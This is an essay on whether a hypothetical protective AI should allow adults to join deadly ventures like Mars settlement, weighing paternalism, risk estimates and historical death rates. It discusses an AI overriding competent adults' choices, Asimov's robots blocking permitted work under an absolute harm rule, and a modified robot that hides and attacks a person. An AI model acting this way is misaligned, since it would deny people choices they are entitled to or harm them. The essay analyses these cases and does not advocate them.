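# Permitting Deadly Frontier Ventures Under a Protective AI: Space and Deep-Sea Settlement

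## The question, and why a protector finds it hard

A frontier venture is an attempt to reach or live in a place where people have not yet lived, at a risk of death far above that of ordinary work. Examples would include settling Mars and building a permanent habitat in the deep sea. In the past, an adult who could find the money and a ship could usually just go. The ethics gets harder if somebody has the power to stop every such attempt, and harder still if machines could do the same work with nobody aboard. Both conditions could hold under a protective AI, a hypothetical AI that has the ability and the duty to keep people from harm, and whose help or refusal decides whether a venture can go ahead. No AI has that authority today, but the ventures and most of the arguments about whether to let people join them already exist.

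Suppose a hundred adults ask such an AI for passage to Mars. They want a one-way mission, meaning a journey planned without a means of return, whose members expect to live out their lives at the destination. They are healthy, they have read the AI's forecast, and they know that many of them may die in the first few years, whether on landing, when an air system fails, or from an illness that any hospital on Earth could treat. They also know that robots could build and run the base, collect rocks and look for signs of life at no risk to anyone, but they still want to go.

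The AI could do four things. It could forbid the trip, which means stopping the hundred even if they find another rocket. It could stand aside, neither blocking them nor lending them anything. It could help by designing the landers, training the crew and running the life support. Or it could send robots to do the work while the hundred stay at home.

The effects of standing aside depend on what the hundred would do without the AI. Suppose 40 of them would die in a venture they put together themselves, and 15 in one that the AI equips. If they would go anyway, standing aside leads to 25 more deaths than helping. If they cannot leave without the AI, standing aside keeps them on Earth just as a ban would, and prevents the 15 deaths that would occur if the AI helped. A protector that counts only deaths should therefore help a group that would go without it and refuse a group that depends on it.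 This is odd, since the two groups may want the same thing for the same reasons.

Sending robots in their place would fully satisfy someone who wants a base built or a sample collected, but the hundred asked to live on Mars, and a robot cannot do that for them. The AI could still combine this option with the others by sending robots ahead to build and test the base and taking people later.

### Paternalism and the dignity of risk

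Forbidding the trip for the hundred's own good would be paternalism, which philosophers since Joel Feinberg have usually divided into soft and hard kinds. Soft paternalism interferes with a choice that endangers the chooser only to make sure it is voluntary and informed. John Stuart Mill gave the classic example in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him; a bystander may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. Hard paternalism overrides a voluntary and informed choice for the chooser's own good. It would keep the man off the bridge even after he heard the warning and chose to cross anyway.

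Few people object to soft paternalism towards the hundred, where the AI may question them, show them how the venture could fail, and make them wait. People disagree about what it may do once the hundred have passed every check and still want to leave.

Refusing to help is an awkward case. A mountain guide who will not take a client up in bad weather has not interfered with the client, who can hire someone else or climb alone. The protective AI has no competitors, so if it declines because Mars would be bad for the hundred, they stay on Earth against their considered will. The refusal then works as hard paternalism, whatever the AI calls it. The AI might have other grounds for declining, such as the cost or the danger to people who never volunteered. Those grounds need their own defence, but they are not paternalistic.

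Critics of hard paternalism often say that it insults the person it protects. Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, gave this complaint a lasting name, "the dignity of risk", in a 1972 essay. He argued that letting people take risks is part of treating them as full persons. He was writing against care that kept disabled people safe by keeping them away from most of ordinary life. In his view, such care degrades the people who receive it, even when it is sincere and kind, because it shows them that others do not trust them to run their own lives.

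The idea does not fully apply to Mars. Perske objected partly to inequality, since carers denied disabled people risks that other adults already took. Nobody lives on Mars, so the hundred cannot point to a neighbour who got permission. They could still make the equality complaint if the same protector lets other adults climb deadly mountains. And a protector that overrules a hundred competent adults on the largest decision of their lives is still treating them as wards, however good its forecasts are. These objections don't establish how large a risk dignity can justify. Perske was concerned with the ordinary hazards of an ordinary life, not a substantial chance of early death.

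### Asimov's robots and the duty to prevent all harm

Isaac Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1947, is an early and very clear example of the problem. Asimov's robots obey a First Law with two halves: a robot may not injure a human being, and it may not allow one to come to harm "through inaction". The story takes place at Hyper Base, a research station on an asteroid, where the staff sometimes have to work in radiation that people can tolerate for a while but that destroys a robot almost at once.

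The second half of the law makes the work nearly impossible. Whenever a technician steps into the radiation, the nearest robot rushes in to drag them out. If the field is weak, the robot succeeds and the job stops. In a stronger field, the robot burns out on the way, and the station loses an expensive machine. The staff tell the robots that a person can stay in the field for half an hour without injury, but the robots answer that the person might forget and stay for an hour.

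That answer is hard to refute on its own terms. People do lose track of time, and the chance that a given technician will do so is small but above zero. A duty to prevent all harm does not exempt small risks, or risks the technician is willing to take. A protective AI under the same duty would refuse the hundred whether their risk of death was 30 per cent or 0.3 per cent, and it would also have to stop them from skiing. Better forecasting would not fix this, because the robots at Hyper Base already have the facts about right. The problem is their rule, which gives them no way to let a person accept a small danger.

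The engineers respond by ordering some robots without the inaction clause. These robots still may not injure anyone, but they can stand by while people work in the field. Then an irritated researcher, Gerald Black, swears at one of them and tells it to get lost. It obeys literally and hides in a room with 62 robots that look exactly like it. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robopsychologist, has to find it, and she explains the danger. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time. Letting go would not count as injuring anyone, since the robot could still prevent the injury. Once the weight was falling, nothing in the shortened law would oblige the robot to catch it. At the end of the story, the robot attacks Calvin, and her colleagues destroy it with gamma rays.

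Asimov's engineers only wanted robots to tolerate brief radiation exposures that informed people had chosen. They did this by removing the robots' entire duty to rescue people, so a modified robot could also leave an unconscious technician to die in the radiation field. An exception for chosen, bounded risks would have served them better, but it is much harder to write because the robot must judge whether the person understands the danger and when the exposure exceeds what they agreed to.

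Calvin's falling weight bears on the choice between helping and standing aside. Suppose the AI flies the hundred to Mars, builds the plant that makes their air, and stops maintaining it in the fifth year. A rule against active harm might count that as mere inaction, but the settlers would die, and they would be there only because of what the AI did earlier. So a protector that helps at the start cannot later stand aside as if it had never been involved, and when it agrees to a one-way mission it takes on a duty that may last for decades.

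A story is a thought experiment about the wording of a rule, not evidence of how real machines behave, and the rules that present AI systems follow are far longer than Asimov's. But people have drawn practical conclusions from his laws for machines that exist or soon will. An essay on care robots in The Conversation starts from an earlier Asimov story, "Runaround", in which two men on Mercury put themselves in danger so that a malfunctioning robot will have to save them. The essay's main example is falling, an everyday hazard after the age of 65. An elderly person can rationally prefer the after-effects of a fall to a life of constant monitoring. A care robot meant to help such people live independently has to let its owner set off on a steep walk, which breaks Asimov's First Law. The essay concludes that robots and relatives should respect a competent adult's decision, neither preventing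 it nor informing on the person who made it.

This argument holds so long as "only minor injury results", so read literally it does not come close to covering Mars. But the limit fits the essay's own example badly. Falls are a leading cause of death by injury among older people, so anyone who lets an eighty-year-old take the steep path already accepts some chance of a death. If the walk is still permissible, that must be because the chance is small, or the walk matters enough to the walker, or both. The hundred's request then differs from the walker's in degree, and a protector needs some way of telling how much danger is too much, which neither autonomy nor safety alone provides.

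### Where the real ventures stand

As of early December 2026, nobody can take the hundred to Mars. The most likely vehicle is Starship, the large reusable rocket that Elon Musk's company SpaceX is developing to carry people and cargo to the Moon and Mars. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released a batch of Starlink communications satellites, but SpaceX cut the flight short for safety, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). The next test, on 13 and 14 November, went better. The ship spent most of a day in space and returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it in its mechanical arms for the first time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). The booster was also meant to return to the tower but splashed down in the Gulf of Mexico. Between the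 two flights, Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, judged that Starship "still has major capabilities to demonstrate" before it can perform complete missions to the Moon or Mars.

On 8 February 2026 Musk wrote that SpaceX had shifted its focus from Mars to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which it might achieve in under ten years, compared with more than twenty for Mars. His reason, according to The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania*, is mostly that trial and error would go faster. Ships can leave for Mars only every 26 months and take about six months to arrive, while a ship can leave for the Moon every ten days and get there in two. The shorter wait also matters for safety, because settlers on the Moon could expect spare parts within weeks. Robert Zubrin, the best-known advocate of Mars settlement, called the change a huge mistake and argued that the Moon lacks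 the resources for a self-sustaining city. US government policy also favors the Moon. A December 2025 executive order calls for a crewed landing by 2028 and for work on a permanent outpost to begin by 2030, and PBS describes the planned base near the lunar south pole as being for both astronauts and robots.

Musk's dates for landing on Mars have slipped for years. His 2017 schedule could have put two crewed ships on the planet by 2024. By May 2025, SpaceX planned to launch five uncrewed Starships in 2026 and land people as soon as 2029. Aerospace America's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan* describes that version, in which Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots would go first to build infrastructure and survey for resources. So a company that wants to settle Mars had planned to send machines ahead of people. In February 2026 Musk said that SpaceX would begin on a Mars city in "about 5 to 7 years".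 On 7 December, Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) reported his latest dates, from a podcast interview. He hopes to land a Starship on Mars in five to six years, without a crew for safety's sake, and expects to land one on the Moon in late 2028. An uncrewed Mars landing is therefore now nearly as far off as a crewed one was supposed to be in 2017. Outside estimates of the Mars timeline range from "multi-decades to never", according to Fortune (2026).

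One crewed voyage does have a named leader, Chun Wang, a cryptocurrency billionaire who commanded a private orbital flight in 2025. SpaceX announced in May 2026 that he will lead a two-year trip around Mars. SpacePolicyOnline's *It’s a Scrub for First Flight of Starship V3* (2026) notes that the company gave no date, and that Wang will first fly around the Moon with Dennis Tito, the first space tourist, and Tito's wife Akiko. The Mars crew will not land and plans to return to Earth. The trip may not happen. The Japanese billionaire Yusaku Maezawa bought a similar flight around the Moon in 2018, chose eight companions, and gave up waiting in 2024.

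If these dates are even roughly right, robots will reach the surface of Mars before any settler does, and a protector would have years to learn from them before it had to answer the hundred.

The AI would first estimate how many people were likely to die, since people can't agree to a risk that no one has described, and check that estimate against earlier frontier ventures. Next it would find out whether machines could go instead, or first, and what people would lose by staying at home. The volunteers would then know what they were consenting to, and the AI could test their consent and account for the dangers to everyone who did not volunteer. After that it would need a rule for how much voluntary risk to permit and, if it allowed the venture, conditions and a way to monitor it.

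## Estimating the chance of death

Nobody has tried what the hundred volunteers propose, so the AI cannot calculate a death rate from past missions to Mars. Engineers deal with this problem by splitting a venture into parts for which they have some evidence, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. For a crewed mission, its main result is a loss-of-crew probability, the estimated chance that the crew will die on the mission.

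### Multiplying the chances of survival

The analyst lists the phases that the crew must get through and gives each one a probability of killing them, assuming they have survived up to that point. If those probabilities are p1, p2 and so on up to pn, the chance of surviving the whole sequence is

S = (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn)

and the loss-of-crew probability is 1 − S. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic and are not a forecast for any real ship.

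| Phase | Assumed chance of death | Still alive, of 1,000 who set out |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1% | 990 |
| Transit | 3% | 960 |
| Landing | 5% | 912 |
| First year on Mars | 10% | 821 |

About 82 per cent survive, so the AI should expect about 18 deaths among the hundred. Adding the four risks gives 19 per cent, which is slightly too high because it applies the landing risk to people who have already died in transit.

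The 18 deaths are an average, which doesn't show how the deaths would be distributed. If all hundred people travel in one ship, a failed landing kills everyone. Splitting them evenly among ten ships, each with the same risk, would give the same average but a far smaller chance of losing the whole group, provided the ships don't all share one defect.

Real assessments get their probabilities from a much finer breakdown. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, describes the model that NASA used late in the life of the Space Shuttle. Almost 200 engineers, astronauts, managers and others contributed. The analysts drew event trees, which branch wherever something can go right or wrong, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to the broken parts or human errors that could cause it. They then added failure rates and estimated the risk of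 death at 1 in 288 for ascent, 1 in 492 in orbit and 1 in 159 for re-entry and landing. Multiplying the three survival chances and subtracting the result from 1 gives a 1 in 85 chance of losing the crew, with an uncertainty range of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123.

By then NASA had lost two Shuttles in 129 flights, or 1 in 65, which the analysts considered good agreement with their model. This agreement supports the model less than it appears to, because the analysts built the model after both accidents and used what had been learned from them.

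An analyst also can't estimate each phase on its own, because damage in one phase can kill people in a later one. In the Shuttle figures, more than half of the risk came during re-entry, but only 14 per cent of it started there. Debris or a tiny meteoroid could damage the heat shield days earlier, and the damage would kill the crew only on the way home. On Mars, a hard landing might crack a pipe that fails eight months later. An analyst who assumed that the base started undamaged would leave that death out of the first-year risk.

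The Shuttle model also left out spacewalks because they varied from mission to mission. An assessment for Mars would need to include them, since settlers would have to go outside to keep the base running.

### A yearly hazard for people who stay

A Shuttle flight lasted a week or two, whereas a one-way mission has no end date, so the AI also needs a death rate for the years after arrival. If this yearly hazard, h, stays constant, the chance of surviving t more years is exp(−ht). With h at 0.02, roughly a 2 per cent risk each year, 82 per cent of those who survive the first year would still be alive ten years later, 67 per cent after twenty and 55 per cent after thirty. With deaths on the way out and in the first year included, about 45 of the original hundred would be alive after those thirty years.

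The formula assumes a constant hazard for convenience. The true rate might fall as settlers learn and stockpile spares, or rise as the machinery wears out. In either case, the analyst adds up the hazard year by year and uses the total in place of ht. The formula also does not show whether people would die separately or together, and in a base with a single air plant they might well die together.

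Deaths alone don't tell a volunteer how much life the trip is likely to cost. Take a 35-year-old who would otherwise live to 85, and count anyone who dies on the way or in the first year as losing all 50 years. The expected number of years lived after departure is then

S × [1 + (1 − exp(−49h)) / h]

With S at 0.82 and h at 0.02, this comes to about 26.5 years, so the volunteer loses 23.5 years on average. If the hazard after the first year were zero, the loss would be only 9 years. Most of the loss therefore comes from the many ordinary years in the settlement. In this example, a perfectly safe launch would add about three months to the volunteer's life on average, a perfectly safe landing about 17 months, and halving the yearly hazard six years.

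This suggests that a protector should worry at least as much about air, water, medicine and spare parts as about the rocket. This is probably even more true of a deep-sea habitat, where the journey takes hours and nearly all of the exposure comes from living there.

### What NASA accepts now, and what it once believed

NASA's loss-of-crew threshold for the first two Artemis Moon landings, planned for 2028, is 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole trip from launch to splashdown. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* reports these figures from a March 2026 audit and compares them with 1 in 10 for Apollo and an actual 1 in 70 for the Shuttle. The two Artemis figures imply a limit of about 1 in 117 for the rest of the trip. The invented Mars venture above, with a risk of 18 per cent before its second year, is more than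 five times as dangerous as the Artemis limit for a complete mission.

A threshold is a level of danger that designers must show they can stay under. Nobody has measured the Artemis risk, because the landers have not flown with people aboard. Engineers rely largely on the kind of modelling described above to show that a design meets the threshold, and the Shuttle's history is a reason to be careful with that modelling.

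The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers gave figures near 1 in 100, while management gave 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Feynman also noted that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25.

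Even the engineers underestimated the risk. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, applied the late Shuttle model, which drew on thirty years of knowledge, to the vehicle as it had been at earlier dates. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays a Florida Today report that NASA's reassessment put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's. By the end of the programme, the risk had fallen to 1 in 90. Orr (2015), citing Hamlin's published paper, gives a slightly lower risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. By any of these estimates, the early risk was about ten times what the engineers thought and about ten thousand times what the managers thought.

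These are also model results, and we can check them roughly against the flight record. If the press figures are right, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was only about 7 per cent. NASA may have been lucky, or the reassessment may be somewhat too pessimistic. Either explanation is much more plausible than the managers' number, which implies that the chance of losing two or more Shuttles in the programme's 135 flights was about one in a million.

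Hamlin found that the Shuttle hardly got safer over its first 25 flights, and that the big gains came in steps after accidents had exposed the main dangers. The risk could also rise. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) recount in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that, to comply with a workplace safety directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank. More foam then struck the orbiter, and the total risk went up by about 80 per cent. So a protector couldn't estimate the risk once and assume that later ships were at least as safe.

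### What clean test flights prove

A lander that fails one time in twenty has a 36 per cent chance of landing safely twenty times in a row. If the AI lands twenty uncrewed ships safely on Mars before anyone boards, the hundred might reasonably feel reassured, but the chance of a failed landing could still be one in twenty.

The usual method is to find the failure rate p at which twenty straight successes would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 gives p of about 0.14, so twenty successful landings put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 14 per cent on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a good approximation of this bound. If the true landing risk were 14 per cent instead of the 5 per cent assumed earlier, the AI should expect 26 deaths by the end of the first year, not 18. To show with the same confidence that the risk is no higher than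 5 per cent, it would need 59 landings without a failure. For 1 per cent, it would need 299.

The best guess is lower than the upper bound. Someone who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely would estimate an average of 1 in 22 after the twenty landings, and good evidence from similar landers could lower that further. Recording only whether each landing succeeded would discard most of the information. Before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets on several flights that ended safely, and officials treated the safe flights as evidence that erosion was tolerable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next". The AI would learn a lot more from the twenty landings if it took apart the valves, seals and engines afterwards, or had robots do it on Mars.

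The 14 per cent also applies only to the machine that flew. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that NASA will not require landers to carry life support or airlocks on their uncrewed demonstration landings on the Moon. SpaceX's Starship lander also won't need the elevator that takes astronauts 115 feet down to the surface. The test landers will therefore weigh less than the crewed ones. NASA officials told the inspector general's auditors that they left out life support after weighing risk, cost and schedule. The auditors objected that NASA was giving up the chance to see how lunar dust affects life support systems. Their own summary, NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, criticizes both the testing and the analysis of how a crew might survive an accident.

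The gap is even wider for settlement. A successful landing is no evidence that an air plant will still be running in its fifth year. To find out, the AI would have to run one on Mars for five years, along with something that uses oxygen and produces waste at roughly the rate people do.

### Radiation and low gravity

Radiation is the best measured of the dangers that would exist even if every machine worked perfectly. Space agencies measure it in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of dose weighted for harm to living tissue. NASA's *Design for Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2023) limits an astronaut to less than 600 mSv over a career, regardless of age or sex.

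A Mars round trip would probably exceed NASA's radiation limit. *Nowcasting Solar Energetic Particle Events for Mars Missions* (2025) gives about 930 mSv for a round trip of roughly 500 days, not counting the stay on the surface. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) uses readings from the Curiosity rover's radiation detector, which measured about 1.84 mSv a day on the way to Mars and about a third of that on the ground. For an 860-day mission, the total is between 980 and 1,170 mSv, depending on how many days the crew spends in flight. According to the same paper, detector readings can't be compared directly with NASA's limit, because the limit refers to a dose averaged over the body's organs and NASA has its own method for calculating it. The estimates are high enough to leave little doubt that the dose would exceed the limit, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

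The AI can use the basis for the dose limit to estimate the risk of death. According to *First evaluation of wearable radiation protection for human deep space exploration*, which reports a test of a protective vest on the uncrewed Artemis I flight, the 600 mSv limit keeps the estimated lifetime risk of dying from the exposure below 3 per cent. If that risk rises in proportion to dose, 1,000 mSv would mean a risk of up to 5 per cent. That is as large as the landing risk in the example, but the deaths would come much later. A volunteer who would otherwise live to 85 loses 50 years by dying in a crash at 35, but 15 by dying of cancer at 70. The radiation from a single round trip is therefore a serious harm, but probably not the main reason to refuse anyone passage.

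Settlers avoid the radiation of a return flight, but they keep accumulating dose for as long as they live on Mars. *Effective dose equivalent estimation for humans on Mars* (2024) calculates about 125 mSv a year on the surface from galactic cosmic rays, which are fast particles from outside the solar system. At that rate a settler would pass NASA's career limit in under five years, not counting the journey. Settlers could cut the dose by living under metres of soil, which is more shielding than any spacecraft could carry. They would then spend much of their lives underground, which some volunteers may not have expected.

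The risk from low gravity is harder to estimate because scientists have almost no evidence. The longest anyone has lived in partial gravity is about three days, on the Moon in 1972. Astronauts who spend much longer weightless on space stations lose bone and muscle, but nobody knows how much of that loss Martian gravity would prevent. A study of mice on the International Space Station, *0.33g mitigates muscle atrophy while 0.67g preserves muscle function*, found that a third of Earth's gravity reduced muscle wasting, while two thirds also preserved muscle function and the normal mix of muscle fibres. Martian gravity is 38 per cent of Earth's, between those two levels and close to the lower one.

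The mouse results are encouraging, but they don't show what thirty years would do to a human heart or skeleton, or whether a pregnancy would go normally. *Spaceflight human optimization and performance*, a review of astronaut fitness, concludes that researchers have not yet identified adequate countermeasures for the Moon and Mars. In The Planetary Society's *Are we ready to send humans to Mars?*, Mark Shelhamer, a former chief scientist of NASA's human research programme, writes that a crew sent today would "probably" survive a three-year round trip, "but not certainly". He doubts they would be fit enough to do much worthwhile exploring. No comparable judgement exists for people who never come back, and any number the AI put on h for a settler's twentieth year would be mostly guesswork.

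### Known, uncertain and unforeseen risks

Cosmic radiation in flight is close to a known risk, since instruments have measured the dose and doctors have at least a rough idea of its effects. Low gravity is an uncertain risk, because analysts know to consider it but don't know how harmful it is. An unforeseen risk is one that analysts omit, or greatly underestimate because they have misunderstood it. Known risks can go into the survival formula as single numbers and uncertain ones as ranges. Unforeseen ones contribute little or nothing, so the estimated chance of death will tend to be too low.

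Benjamin and colleagues tried to estimate how far such assessments understate the risk. They removed from the Shuttle model what NASA had learned from its two accidents. They found that just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given at the time. For the hurriedly developed Soviet rocket family that includes Soyuz, they put the initial ratio at about ten. The American Delta rocket had hardly any gap, because its designers had replaced the parts that failed in its predecessor, Thor.

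Benjamin and colleagues use these cases to propose margins for new systems. When a new technology is developed under significant time pressure, and cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety, they would add about four times the known risk, bringing the total to about five times the known risk. If safety comes first and staff can speak up, they would add only about twice the known risk, even under the same time pressure. A protector could probably arrange those better conditions, but the technology would still be new.

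If the 18 per cent in the earlier example covers only known risks, a margin for unknown ones should multiply the underlying hazard, which means raising the survival chance S to the third or fifth power. The expected deaths among the hundred then rise from 18 to 45 with the smaller margin and to 63 with the larger one. Multiplying the probability itself by five would give 90 per cent, which is too high because probabilities this large don't rise in proportion to the hazard. The margins come mostly from rockets, so applying them to a year of life in a Martian base is a stretch, but the calculation shows how much the answer can depend on risks the model leaves out.

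Experience shrinks the gap slowly. Across the vehicles that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the total risk of loss fell by half after about 40 flights, as engineers found and fixed hidden problems. The launch window for Mars opens every 26 months, so 40 flights at one ship per window would take about 87 years. Sending 40 ships in a single window would be quicker, but all of them would fly with the same undiscovered faults.

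### What a much better forecaster could change

John Shannon, the Shuttle programme manager in 2011, said of the early danger that "there was no way to know at the time", which is only partly convincing. Nobody could have worked out the figure of 1 in 9 in 1981. But NASA's own records documented the eroded seals before Challenger flew, and Feynman shows that officials relaxed their standards each time a flawed part survived. Benjamin and colleagues class both Shuttle accidents as underappreciated risks, meaning that people had some sign of the problem and misjudged it. A forecaster that read every inspection report, had no stake in the launch date and noticed that a seal wasn't behaving as designed could have identified much of the danger.

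A protective AI could also estimate the risk for each ship instead of relying on an average. Suppose 5 per cent of landers fail because one in twenty leaves the factory with a bad valve. An AI that can detect the bad valve can ground that ship, and the estimated risk for the other nineteen is then much lower. If gusts of wind in the last seconds before touchdown cause the failures instead, the AI may estimate the 5 per cent rate very precisely and still be unable to predict which ship will crash.

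Radiation risk divides similarly, into solar storms and cosmic rays. According to NASA's guidance, nobody can yet predict solar storms accurately, and existing forecasting systems cover the Earth and the Moon and can't be applied directly to a voyage to Mars. Warning would give a crew time to build a shelter. In one NASA analysis, rearranging water bags and cargo inside a capsule cut the crew's storm dose from more than 200 mSv to less than 70 mSv. Better forecasts could therefore prevent harm from storms, but they would do little about cosmic rays, which arrive all the time and which ordinary spacecraft shielding reduces by only about 7 per cent.

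More intelligence can't fully replace missing observations either. The AI might simulate the human body well enough to narrow the range of estimates for low gravity, but it would still have to check the simulation against data from people, or at least from animals kept for years in a centrifuge or on Mars. It would also need observations to predict how a few dozen people will treat each other after a decade in sealed rooms. For questions like these, the first settlers would supply the data that everyone else's forecast depended on.

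## Comparing the risk with earlier frontier ventures

On the invented figures, the AI should expect between 18 and 63 of the hundred to die before their second year on Mars, depending on how much it allows for dangers nobody has foreseen. It can check that range against a reference class, a set of past cases used to judge a new one. Choosing the cases is hard because nothing in the past closely matches a settlement on Mars. The first English colonists in Virginia waited months for supply ships, as Martian settlers would, but they could breathe the air and sometimes buy corn from their neighbours. Astronauts have depended on machinery to stay alive, as the settlers would, but never more than a few days from home.

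### How many people died

The table gives the share of people who died in each venture. The periods differ a lot, so a figure for eight months and a figure for several years don't measure quite the same danger.

| Venture | Period | Set out | Died | Share who died | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magellan's fleet | 1519–22 | 245 | 129 | 53% | Hunger, scurvy, fighting |
| First Jamestown settlers | May 1607 to January 1608 | 104 | 66 | 63% | Disease, probably from bad water |
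| All emigrants to Virginia | 1606–24 | About 7,300 | 6,040 | 83% | Disease, hunger, war |
| Plymouth colonists | Winter of 1620–21 | 102 | About 50 | About 50% | Scurvy, other disease, exposure |
| Franklin's last expedition | From 1845 | 129 | 129 | 100% | Disputed |
| Scott's and Shackleton's Antarctic expeditions | 1910–17 | About 120 | 8 | 7% | Cold, hunger, scurvy |
| US air mail pilots | 1918–27 | About 200 | 34 or 35 | About 17% | Crashes |
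| First-time Everest climbers | 1990–2005 | 1,916 | 33 | 1.7% | Illness, falls, avalanches |
| First-time Everest climbers | 2006–19 | 3,408 | About 34 | 1.0% | Illness, falls, avalanches |
| People launched towards orbit | Since 1961 | More than 600 | 18 | About 3% | Failures at launch and on return |

The Magellan row follows Fernández Morente's *Los hombres de la primera vuelta al mundo* (2023), which combines seven crew lists from the Spanish archives. Besides the 129 dead, it counts 89 men who returned to Spain and 29 who deserted, disappeared or were captured. These add up to 247, two more than the number who sailed, so even this careful count is slightly inexact. González Fernández's *Resultados y enseñanzas de la primera vuelta al mundo* starts from 239 men and estimates about 103 deaths, or 43 per cent. It also corrects the popular story that only 18 of the 239 men came home. Those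 18 returned on the *Victoria*, the one ship that sailed all the way round, but dozens of others reached Spain by different routes. The popular story implies a loss of 92 per cent, about twice the real death rate.

Most of the men who returned were the 55 aboard the *San Antonio*, whose crew deserted in the Strait of Magellan in November 1520 and sailed back to Spain. Of the other 190 men, 129 (68 per cent) died. The hundred couldn't turn back from a one-way mission, so this higher figure may be the fairer comparison for them.

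At Jamestown, 38 of the original 104 settlers were still alive by January 1608, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Early Jamestown Settlement*. Two winters later the Powhatan, whose land the English had settled on, cut the fort off from food, and only 60 of about 240 people inside survived. The total of 6,040 deaths up to 1624 comes from the Library of Congress timeline *1620-1639* and includes deaths at sea. Some of those who died had lived in Virginia for years, so the 83 per cent death rate is not the risk of dying in the first year. At Plymouth, half the company died within two or three months, according to the colony's governor, William Bradford.

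Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left England in 1845 to find a sea route north of Canada, shows how badly an early death rate can mislead. *Franklin expedition lead exposure*, a study of the crew's bones, reports that 24 of the 129 men died in the first three years. At that rate, about 7 per cent a year, a forecaster would have expected about seven deaths in the fourth year. In April 1848 the 105 survivors left their icebound ships and tried to walk out, and all of them died. *Cannibalism*, a forensic review, lists lead poisoning, botulism and scurvy among the proposed causes of the disaster. Whatever the cause, the men shared ships, food and a route out, much as settlers on Mars would share an air plant.

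The Antarctic row combines Robert Falcon Scott's last expedition, which lost five men on the way back from the South Pole, with Ernest Shackleton's expedition of 1914–17, which lost three. Everyone aboard Shackleton's *Endurance* survived after ice crushed the ship. The three men died on the other side of the continent, where they were laying supplies for a crossing that never took place. This row probably overstates the usual danger, because some parties of the period lost nobody, including the one Roald Amundsen led to the pole ahead of Scott.

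The air mail figures are approximate. USPS's *List of Airmail Pilots Employed by the Post Office Department* gives some 200 pilots hired through 1925. San Diego Air & Space Museum's *A Very Dangerous Venture* counts 35 deaths between 1918 and 1926, while FreightWaves' *The dangerous job of delivering mail by air* counts 34 up to 1927. Many pilots stayed only a few weeks, so the risk was higher for those who made a career of it. A pilot could also die soon after being hired. John Charlton, employed from 25 to 30 October 1919, is listed in Air Mail Pioneers' *Fatalities in the Line of Duty*. The same list includes Frank McCusker, who jumped from his plane at 200 feet at the first sign of fire.

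*Mountaineers on Mount Everest* (Huey, Carroll and colleagues, 2020) covers people making their first attempt by the usual routes in spring. It excludes the local workers whom expeditions hire, partly because the records are incomplete. It also excludes 2014, when an avalanche killed 16 of those workers, and 2015, when an earthquake closed the mountain. The two Everest rows therefore show the risk to people who wanted to climb, but omit much of the risk to the workers who carried their equipment.

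Many of the people counted in the spaceflight row flew several times, so the risk of a single flight has been lower than 3 per cent. Four of the dead were Soviet cosmonauts on two Soyuz flights, and the other 14 were the crews of the Shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*.

The estimate of 18 deaths among the hundred is close to the air mail pilots' toll. The estimates that allow for unforeseen dangers are 45, a little below Plymouth's losses, and 63, which matches the losses in Jamestown's first eight months. Some of the old causes of death should be much less of a threat on Mars, since any crew now would know how to prevent scurvy and test its water. But a failed air supply would kill settlers far faster than bad water killed anyone in Virginia. The colonies' death rates therefore can't be applied directly to Mars, but they make the two higher estimates hard to dismiss, because both colonies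 lost about half their people or more within a year of landing.

### Who chose to go

The best-known evidence that people once volunteered eagerly for such ventures is a newspaper advertisement that Shackleton probably never placed. It seeks men for a "hazardous journey" with low wages, bitter cold and a doubtful return. Enthusiasts have searched for the original for decades without finding it, and the earliest known versions appear in American books from the 1940s, some twenty years after Shackleton died.

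By Shackleton's own account, nearly 5,000 people applied to join his 1914 expedition, and he picked 56. Scott had received about 8,000 applications for his. Shackleton's applicants knew they could die, because newspapers had reported the deaths of Scott's polar party less than a year before Shackleton announced his plans.

Shackleton's volunteers understood that cold could kill them, but nobody could have explained to them exactly how. *History of accidental hypothermia* finds no mention of hypothermia in the literature of the Antarctic expeditions between 1895 and 1922. On an earlier Shackleton journey, the doctor's thermometer did not go low enough to read the temperatures of three of the four men. Settlers on Mars would have a similarly incomplete understanding of the dangers of low gravity.

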